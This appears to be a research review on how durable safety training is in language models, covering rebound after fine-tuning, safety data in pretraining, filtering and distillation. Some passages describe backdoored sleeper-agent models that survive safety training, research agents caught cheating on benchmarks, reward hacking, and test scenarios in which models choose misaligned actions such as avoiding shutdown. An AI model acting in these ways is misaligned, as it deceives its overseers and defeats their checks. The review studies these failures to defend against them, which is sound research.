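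The researchers then trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, to write stories with requested features. They used three methods to fine-tune the models not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned at the larger of two learning rates.

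| Fine-tuning against twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control's 12% probably reflects mistakes by the language model that classified the stories, since the control had never learned to write twists. Filtering alone left many more twists than that, so it did not remove even the visible behaviour. The model fine-tuned with randomisation is the fairest comparison because it started level with the control. It was ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps but not after 3,000.

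Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The loss is firmer evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached. The probes could also still detect the twist feature in the fine-tuned models, especially after fine-tuning at the smaller learning rate.

### The elasticity argument

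Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Jain and colleagues' result suggests that this happens because the new training disturbs a thin wrapper. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are elastic, meaning that a pretrained model resists alignment and an aligned model tends to move back towards its pretrained behaviour.

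Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a hundred takes about 6.6. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller third one. They derive that as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes more than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring, representing the larger dataset, stretches less.

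The key assumption is that the model has trained on all three datasets pooled together. Its predictions are then an average of their contents, weighted by size, and the order of training has no effect. In practice, fine-tuning changes a model a great deal because it comes last. If the assumption were literally true, alignment would be almost impossible. With a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, the alignment data would contribute only about 0.1% of the average.

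Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which they name as their main theoretical limitation. The sign of their result is also a problem. Their measure is a constant minus the compressed length, so it rises when compression improves, but they interpret the rise they derive as damage.

The theorem thus describes how little a small dataset counts in a pooled mixture, and does not show that a trained network resists change. The pretraining data do not act on the model during fine-tuning, so only experiments can show whether the weights themselves pull it back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that the pretraining data pull on the model orders of magnitude more strongly than the alignment data.

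### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three equal stages, saved a copy after each and collected its answers to new prompts. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from large (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, training on them would give a lower loss even without any pull towards the pretrained state.

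In a test of rebound, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The more positive reviews a model had seen, the faster its output turned negative, after which the decline slowed. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. A small number of recent examples undid the effect of a larger number of earlier ones, which does not fit the idea that data influence a model in proportion to their amount.

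Ji and colleagues compared versions of the Qwen model with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights and found that the rebound was stronger in the larger ones. A version with 72 billion weights also rebounded. The rebound was also stronger after more pretraining, in copies of the small open model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, and a larger model may learn more from the same new examples. Either effect would speed up the decline even without a pull towards pretraining.

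When Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models again rebounded, and larger models rebounded more strongly. A model pulled back toward its earlier training would behave this way, but so would one that quickly adapts to its most recent data. Training on unrelated data would be a better test, because that data would not push the model back.

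### Back to baseline, with a residue

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran such a test and also derived how each fine-tuning step changes S, the probability that the model gives an answer of the wanted kind. In the simplest case, the model chooses between one wanted and one unwanted answer, and each step affects only that choice. Their formula then reduces to

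ΔS = 2η·S(1 − S)(q − S),

where η is the learning rate and q is the share of wanted answers in the training data. They split 2(q − S) into a driving force, 2q − 1, which depends on the data, and a rebound force, 1 − 2S, which depends only on the model's current state.

In this simple case, the rebound force pushes S towards one half, wherever pretraining left it. If pretraining left S at 0.2 and it is now 0.3, the force pushes it further from its pretrained value. Pretraining can still matter in the full formula by affecting how an update on one text changes the model's predictions on others.

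The rebound force also depends on how varied the answers are. With several possible answers of each kind, it becomes

−S·A + (1 − S)·B,

where A is the sum of the squared probabilities within the wanted answers and B the same sum for the unwanted ones. Suppose S is 0.9 and the unwanted answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, so B is 0.1. If the model has learned a single fixed refusal, A is 1 and the force is −0.89. If it has learned ten equally likely refusals, A is 0.1 and the force is −0.08. Narrow training data should therefore produce alignment that is easier to reverse.

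Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning open models on refusals and safe answers of increasing variety, from one repeated sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data started at the same level of safety but lost it faster in later training and ended up less safe. This also happened when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety, which is the best evidence for something like elasticity. But the models had already trained on the same instructions just before the safety stage, so it is hard to say whether they were returning to their pretrained behaviour or to that recent fine-tuning.

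The rebound occurred after both safe and harmful fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained some models on bad advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated questions. A few steps of training on good advice largely removed the misbehaviour. In these tests, harmful fine-tuning was no harder to reverse than safe fine-tuning.

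The return to baseline was incomplete, however. Huang and colleagues brought models back to within half a percentage point of their original score, or three points for the misalignment task, and then repeated the first stage of training. Models that had originally spent longer in that stage relearned it faster, an effect the researchers call rehearsal priming.

They also measured the average log probability that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, gave to each token of the first-stage data. In one run with safe answers, it was −1.376 for the model before either stage, −1.152 for a model with 128 first-stage steps and −1.041 for one with 1,024, although all three were about equally safe. The last value means that each token was on average about 40% more probable than at the start. Some of this increase may come from familiarity with the kind of text, because both stages used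 questions from the same dataset, but that explains the increase between 128 and 1,024 steps less well.

This residue resembles the marks of their former type that reprogrammed cells keep. A simple pull towards the pretrained state would not explain it, because the models keep a trace of what happened after pretraining. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should not judge alignment from behaviour alone, because a repaired model may become misaligned again after a few steps of harmful training.

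### A conditional behaviour that survived safety training

Some behaviours added by fine-tuning are much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was more persistent in larger models.

The researchers added this cue-triggered behaviour after pretraining, so a behaviour does not need to start early to persist. Persistence seems to depend on whether later training can affect the behaviour. If the safety data never contain the cue, the loss depends very little on how the model would respond to it, so gradient descent does little to change that response. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, appears on ordinary prompts, where training on good advice can correct it directly.

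A behaviour that safety training misses may still be detectable inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for this purpose. They recorded the models' internal signals for contrasting answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average signal for "no" from the average for "yes". They scored new prompts by how far their signals pointed in the resulting direction. A prompt with the cue that triggers the behaviour scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

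MacDiarmid and colleagues say this worked because the signals for the two kinds of prompt were so different that many other directions would also have separated them. The researchers had planted the cue deliberately, and a conditional behaviour that arises by accident might not stand out as clearly.

### Ten alignment failures and what "mitigated" means

Fine-tuning can also improve behaviour beyond the examples it uses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as researchers, running them on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. For each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants), five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a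 training method, used it to fine-tune a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap. For each failure, they combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another would score 10%, compared with an ordinary average of 26%. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

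The best-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model in all ten cases on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. "Mitigated" therefore means the failure became less common on several independent measures, not that it disappeared. In the runs that tested parts of the set-up on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

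Chen and colleagues found that methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Huang and colleagues similarly found that alignment lasted better when the training data were more varied, although they measured persistence rather than breadth.

About three-quarters of the methods trained the model on its own outputs, and the rules forbade copying a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the model's own non-sycophantic answers. The model could therefore already behave as wanted, and training made it do so more often. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning tends to amplify abilities from pretraining. The study did not test how quickly the failures would return, and Chen and colleagues note that they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

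In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. In this experiment the agent had optimised the audit score directly, so Petri no longer provided an independent check.

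*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. Their method cannot address a failure that the benchmarks miss, such as a conditional behaviour whose cue appears in none of the tests.

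### Looking for changed mechanisms

None of these results shows whether longer or deeper post-training replaces a model's internal mechanisms or only changes how it uses them. Huang and colleagues' theory applies to short fine-tuning runs on limited data, because it assumes that the way one update affects other predictions stays roughly constant. They suspect that lasting alignment requires training beyond the point where this assumption holds. Jain and colleagues' exceptions at larger learning rates also suggest this, as do Rofin and colleagues' measurements of how far a model's internal representations rotate.

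Researchers look for new mechanisms by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's signals as combinations of a few features from a long list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers trained one on a pretrained model and used it to find features that became more active after fine-tuning and caused misaligned behaviour. This suggests that fine-tuning can reuse features learned in pretraining. But a list learned only from the pretrained model cannot include features that fine-tuning added, so the method is biased towards finding reuse.

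The opposite error is to mistake a rotated feature for a new one. Suppose a feature lies along the direction (1, 0) before fine-tuning and along (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. A tool that compares signals along fixed directions would show an old feature weakening and a new one appearing. According to the survey, current methods cannot reliably distinguish rotated features from new ones, so an apparently new feature needs further testing.

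One partial remedy is to fine-tune the autoencoder in stages, first on the pretrained model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only in the last stage probably came from fine-tuning. Even then, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect on the model's behaviour before concluding that the model uses it.

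## Safety training before and after the end of pretraining

If fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper around what pretraining taught, developers might get more durable safety by putting safety data into pretraining. Several groups have tried this with small models. Most of their experiments change more than the timing of the safety data, so they cannot show that a model keeps longest what it learns first.

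Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of refusals and can either scatter them through a trillion tokens of web text or save them for post-training. Scattered refusals reach the model earlier, and nearly every one shares a training step with ordinary text. If the developer does both, the model sees the refusals twice. If that model then keeps refusing more reliably after later fine-tuning than one that saw the refusals only in post-training, the reason could be the timing, the mixing or the amount.

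### Dividing a fixed amount of data between two stages

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, held the amount constant in one of their experiments. They trained language models with 135 million weights, and some with one billion, in three stages:

1. They pretrained the smaller models on about 10 billion tokens of web text.
2. They post-trained each model on a much smaller target dataset, either music written out as text or instructions with answers.
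3. They fine-tuned it on a different subject, such as chemistry, for 200 million tokens in the case of the smaller models.

The third stage represents a customer adapting a finished model. Feng and colleagues measured the loss on unseen examples of the target data after the second stage, to see how well the model had learned the data, and again after the third, to see how much it had kept.

In the first experiment, they mixed none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the music into pretraining. They then post-trained every model on music until its predictions of unseen music stopped improving. All the models then predicted music about equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models pretrained on more of the music predicted music better. A developer who had compared the models only at the end of post-training would have missed this difference.

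The models with early exposure had also trained on more music, so the second experiment gave every model one pass through the music, divided between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the model worse at predicting music right after post-training, but better after it had then trained on chemistry. Extra training on music therefore cannot explain why early exposure helped.

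Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also state that retention improved consistently as more of the music moved into pretraining. That would make the extreme with the most music in pretraining the best for retention. An intermediate split makes sense for a developer who also cares how the model performs before anyone fine-tunes it.

Even when the amount of music data is fixed, putting it in pretraining could help either because the model sees it earlier or because it is mixed with web text. Another test suggests that mixing helps even late in training. Feng and colleagues replaced 1% of the post-training data with ordinary web text, a technique called replay, and the smaller models kept more of the target skill after the third stage. Dropout during post-training also helped. Both techniques added to the benefit of early exposure, although replay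 improved retention less in the larger models.

The benefit of early exposure held for four combinations of datasets and many learning rates. But none of the data concerned safety, and the researchers measured prediction rather than behaviour. They also fine-tuned only on example texts, without reinforcement learning.

### Why early exposure might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network like the one that Springer and colleagues analysed. Some features are needed for every task, but at different strengths, and others are needed only for the target task.

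Suppose the target task needs a shared feature at strength 3 and a specialised one at strength 2, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. General text and the later fine-tuning data need the shared feature at strength 1 and never use the specialised one. Without early exposure, pretraining leaves the strengths at 1 and 0, so the target loss is 4 + 4 = 8. Post-training raises the shared feature to 3, which cuts the loss to 4. It cannot raise the specialised feature, because the gradient for each layer's weight is proportional to the other layer's weight, and both are zero. Later fine-tuning lowers the shared feature back to 1, which returns the loss to 8.

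With early exposure, the specialised feature has already begun to grow, so post-training can bring the shared feature to strength 3 and the specialised one to 2, which reduces the loss to 0. Later fine-tuning still returns the shared feature to 1 but leaves the specialised one unchanged, and the loss ends at 4. A small amount of target data can be enough. If it makes up a fraction α of pretraining and the feature has strength β in the target task, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is αβ, which only has to be large enough for the network to start learning it.

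In this example, early exposure also lowers the loss right after post-training, whereas the models in the first music experiment did equally well at that point. Real networks can presumably learn some new features during post-training, so the theory explains the better retention more convincingly than the equal scores.

### Changing only the schedule

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested timing in transformers small enough for their internal workings to be analyzed. In the first task, a two-layer network received strings of five symbols and had to copy either the first or the last symbol, with four solved examples showing which rule applied. One group of networks trained on both rules equally throughout. The other started with 90% of one rule and 10% of the other, and moved steadily to an even split.

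All 100 networks on the uneven schedule learned to solve new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 on the even one. The researchers then trained the successful networks to refuse one rule and keep following the other. Networks from the even schedule also refused many strings they should have answered, especially early in this training, while those from the uneven schedule made this mistake much less often. The result was the same whichever rule the network had to refuse.

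The difference seems to come from how the networks had stored the two rules. When Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention in networks from the even schedule, accuracy dropped to 52% on one rule and 43% on the other, so both rules depended on the same part. In networks from the uneven schedule, disabling it left accuracy at 2% on one rule and 99% on the other. Refusal training built on existing parts, so its effect spread from one rule to the other when they shared a part.

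The uneven schedule changed the amount of practice on each rule as well as the timing, since one rule made up about 70% of the practice on average. A second task avoided this problem. The networks learned artificial sentences about people, some of which broke rules such as "Bob must be a builder". In one schedule, a constant 40% of the sentences broke the rules. In the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, but the total number of rule-breaking sentences was the same. Fine-tuning then used only sentences that followed the rules.

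Both groups of networks almost stopped breaking the rules when writing freely. When given the start of a sentence that triggered a particular rule, the networks on the rising schedule were less likely than the others to break it. They had finished pretraining on mostly rule-breaking sentences, so their advantage came from having learned the rules while violations were rare. Timing mattered here even though both schedules mixed the two kinds of sentence in the same total amounts.

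Bruijns and colleagues do not know whether this carries over to large models, which learn many tasks at once. Separate storage could also have a drawback that they did not test. If refusal training can change one behaviour without disturbing another, later fine-tuning might also remove a refusal without disturbing anything else.

### When to start the safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that began receiving safety data at different points in pretraining. The models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 600 billion tokens. A language model made the safety data by rewriting harmful web pages. In some versions it kept the facts but explained the danger, and it turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, harmful passages also contained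 a special marker at about one in twenty positions, so that the model being trained learned to predict the marker near such content.

Three models were trained on safety data, one starting from the beginning, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. Until then, the second and third were trained only on text that raters had classed as safe. A fourth model was trained only on safe text, without the safety data.

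Sam and colleagues also generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling chose each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam wrote ten candidate answers in parallel and discarded the half for which the model gave the marker the highest probability of coming next. The table shows which starting point made the models least likely to comply with harmful requests.

| When the researchers tested the model | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
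|---|---|---|
| Right after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning that included safety examples | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |

In this study, introducing safety data earlier worked better only with SafeBeam, although Feng and colleagues cite the study as showing that earlier is better. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, and an earlier start gives the model more practice at that link. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more easily using the internal signals of models that had seen safety data earlier, especially when the data included the marker. With ordinary sampling, some delay was better. The study's researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they did not test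 this.

Starting earlier also meant seeing more safety data. The model could see safety data during 600 billion tokens of training with the earliest start, 480 billion with the second and 240 billion with the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter beyond quantity. Their argument is not conclusive, because if the best amount of rewritten text lay somewhere in the middle, the results would look the same even if timing had no effect. To separate timing from quantity, a developer would have to give each model the same number of safety tokens, packed more densely for later starts.

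The model pretrained only on safe text had never seen harmful material or refusals, and right after pretraining it was the most likely of the four to continue a harmful request. Starting safety training early did not make the models less capable. The average score on seven general tests was 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for the second, 35.6% for the third and 36.1% for safe text only.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

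Pretraining data also contain a great deal of text about artificial intelligence, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave the same way. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first got ordinary web text, and the second got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision. The AI systems choose the harmful option in one model's documents and the responsible option in the other's.

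To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether the effect generalised. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

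| Pretraining data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data had no examples of how an AI should reason through a difficult choice, whereas the good examples often described the misaligned option and why the AI rejected it.

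They then gave all four models the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, some of them about safety. With a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training therefore did not erase the difference. Without the system prompt, it slightly raised the first model's rate of misaligned actions. The researchers attribute this increase to the safety conversations dealing mainly with dangerous requests from users, not with an AI's own ambitions.

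A two-option question is a limited test of behaviour. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect a weak preference more than a settled inclination to misbehave. Picking the right option is also much easier than acting well over a long task with tools, which these models could not do. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options but trained only one model for each condition, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In a separate test, the added documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

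Adding documents about well-behaved AI also slightly lowered scores on tests of general ability. The average across seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them only near the end.

### Late training that lasted

Tice and colleagues tested adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base-model training. The model read about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a tenth of what the other models had read. Before post-training, these late documents changed the model's choices more than documents spread over the whole of training did. If a model kept best what it learned first, the late documents should have had little effect.

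After post-training, the order reversed slightly. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in a short extra stage after midtraining. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on an early start, and developers could add it to an existing base model without repeating pretraining. The learning rate could be part of the reason, because midtraining raised it again, and in the image networks described earlier, larger steps late in training overcame much of the influence of earlier training.

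The results for documents about misaligned AI are more direct evidence against early lock-in. When the researchers added these documents throughout training, the model was less misaligned after post-training than a model trained on ordinary text, though more misaligned than one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The added documents may have given it a clearer internal representation of misaligned behaviour, which post-training could target. When the researchers added the documents late, the increase in misalignment survived post-training in some runs, so in those runs the same kind of material had a more lasting effect than it did when added throughout.

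This explanation would also fit the poor result of the model trained only on safe text in Sam and colleagues' study, and the selective refusals in the copying task. In all three cases, later training worked better when the network had already been exposed to the behaviour and could distinguish it from others. Tice and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and say they cannot yet explain several of these patterns.

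### Late training that faded

The effects of documents added late in training do not always last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 to 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy on about as many questions and answers with a similar message. Another language model then judged how well each model took animal welfare into account on a test of 26 questions.

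At first, the model that had read the documents scored 76.8% and the other model scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals, they scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison shows that a large initial advantage can disappear quickly in unrelated training. It does not show that documents work better than questions and answers, because the first model learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from only 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they taught the values to a model that had already been instruction-tuned. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when they started from the base version of the same model in another experiment, instruction tuning still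 greatly reduced the effect, although reinforcement learning from a model's feedback did not.

The amount of text may matter more. The late stage in the larger study contained about 100 times as many synthetic tokens, which made up half of the text in one version and a much smaller share in the other. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used only documents about animal welfare at that stage. Their test also required written answers, so a change of style could affect the score, and nobody has checked how well the judging model agrees with human experts.

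### Knowledge missing from the pretraining data

Filtering differs from safety training because it doesn't rely on later training to preserve a learned behavior. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data, so the model never learned it. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, later fine-tuned the filtered model on school mathematics and tested its knowledge of the removed subject. It answered 24.6% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 25.2% after.

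They gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had learned the subject in pretraining and then undergone unlearning, which is later training meant to remove particular knowledge. Its score rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, mostly during the first pass through the mathematics problems. Since the model did not learn biology from those problems, some of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Jain and colleagues similarly found that a wrapper can hide an old ability.

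The filtered model had no hidden knowledge to recover. This test shows that harmless fine-tuning does not bring the missing knowledge back, but it does not show how quickly someone could deliberately teach it to the model. Filtering can keep a model from learning a dangerous fact, but the results from training only on safe text suggest that a model that has seen no harmful requests has not learned to refuse them.

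### Passing safety on to another model

Because pretraining is expensive, Shang and colleagues asked whether distillation could transfer safety from a model that had learned it in pretraining to one that had not. In distillation, one model, the teacher, guides the training of another, the student. The teacher was SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights whose pretraining included rewritten harmful pages, refusals and educational articles. The main student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size.

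The student writes its own reply to a prompt. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities p with the teacher's probabilities q and reduces

Σ p ln(p/q),

summed over the possible next tokens. Suppose the student gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, with the rest of the probability on a safe one. The sum is then about 2.1, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. The researchers combined this with ordinary training on instructions so that the student kept its general abilities.

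The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over four tests, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability. All the models also had ordinary safety post-training.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
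| Ordinary model, safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, guided on its own replies | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Student, trained on the teacher's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student of a teacher with safety post-training only | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

The successful student learned its safety through distillation after ordinary pretraining had ended, and it still kept that safety through later fine-tuning better than it would have with ordinary post-training. Safety learned after pretraining can therefore withstand fine-tuning. Both controls failed, so distillation alone was not enough. The student needed both a teacher with robust safety and guidance at the points where its own replies began to go wrong. A teacher's replies rarely contain such errors, so a student that only imitates them gets little practice at correcting itself.

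The student did not become as robust as the teacher, and the advantage shrank in larger students from another family of models. After training on mathematics, a Llama student with eight billion weights complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the same model with ordinary safety post-training. The method also gave less protection against harmful data. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics with unsafe questions and answers and tested the models on similar questions. With 10% unsafe data, the student complied 51.0% of the time and the ordinary model 57.4%. With 20% or more, the two were about equal, while the teacher complied 23.2% of the time at 20% and 40.8% at 40%.

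The teacher's weak scores suggest that safety pretraining reduces general ability, which seems to conflict with the small differences that Sam and colleagues found between different starts. But all their models were trained on safe or rewritten data, so the study had no ordinary model for comparison. The teacher and SmolLM2 may also have been pretrained on different amounts of text, in which case the safety data would not account for the whole gap in their scores.

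Distillation also passed on a teacher's lack of knowledge. With the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher, a student that knew the hazardous biology dropped to 31.3% on the test and scored 32.0% after the mathematics. The student lost much less general ability than the teacher had lost, but more than the model that underwent ordinary unlearning.

### Practice at frontier developers

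Researchers outside the leading companies say that those companies work on safety mainly in post-training. Sam and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that most deployed systems still relied on methods that developers apply after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning from human preferences, and Shang and colleagues also call post-training the prevailing approach. These descriptions are general, so a company may also filter its pretraining data or add documents to it.

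Post-training at these companies is also more extensive than in the experiments. Tice and colleagues list several methods common there that they did not test: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, long training in reasoning, training a model to reason about written safety rules, and training it on another model's feedback based on written principles. A difference that remained after two million conversations might not remain after such training. Tice and colleagues leave open whether the influence of pretraining would persist through more post-training, and whether it would prevent misbehaviour more sophisticated than choosing the wrong one of two options.
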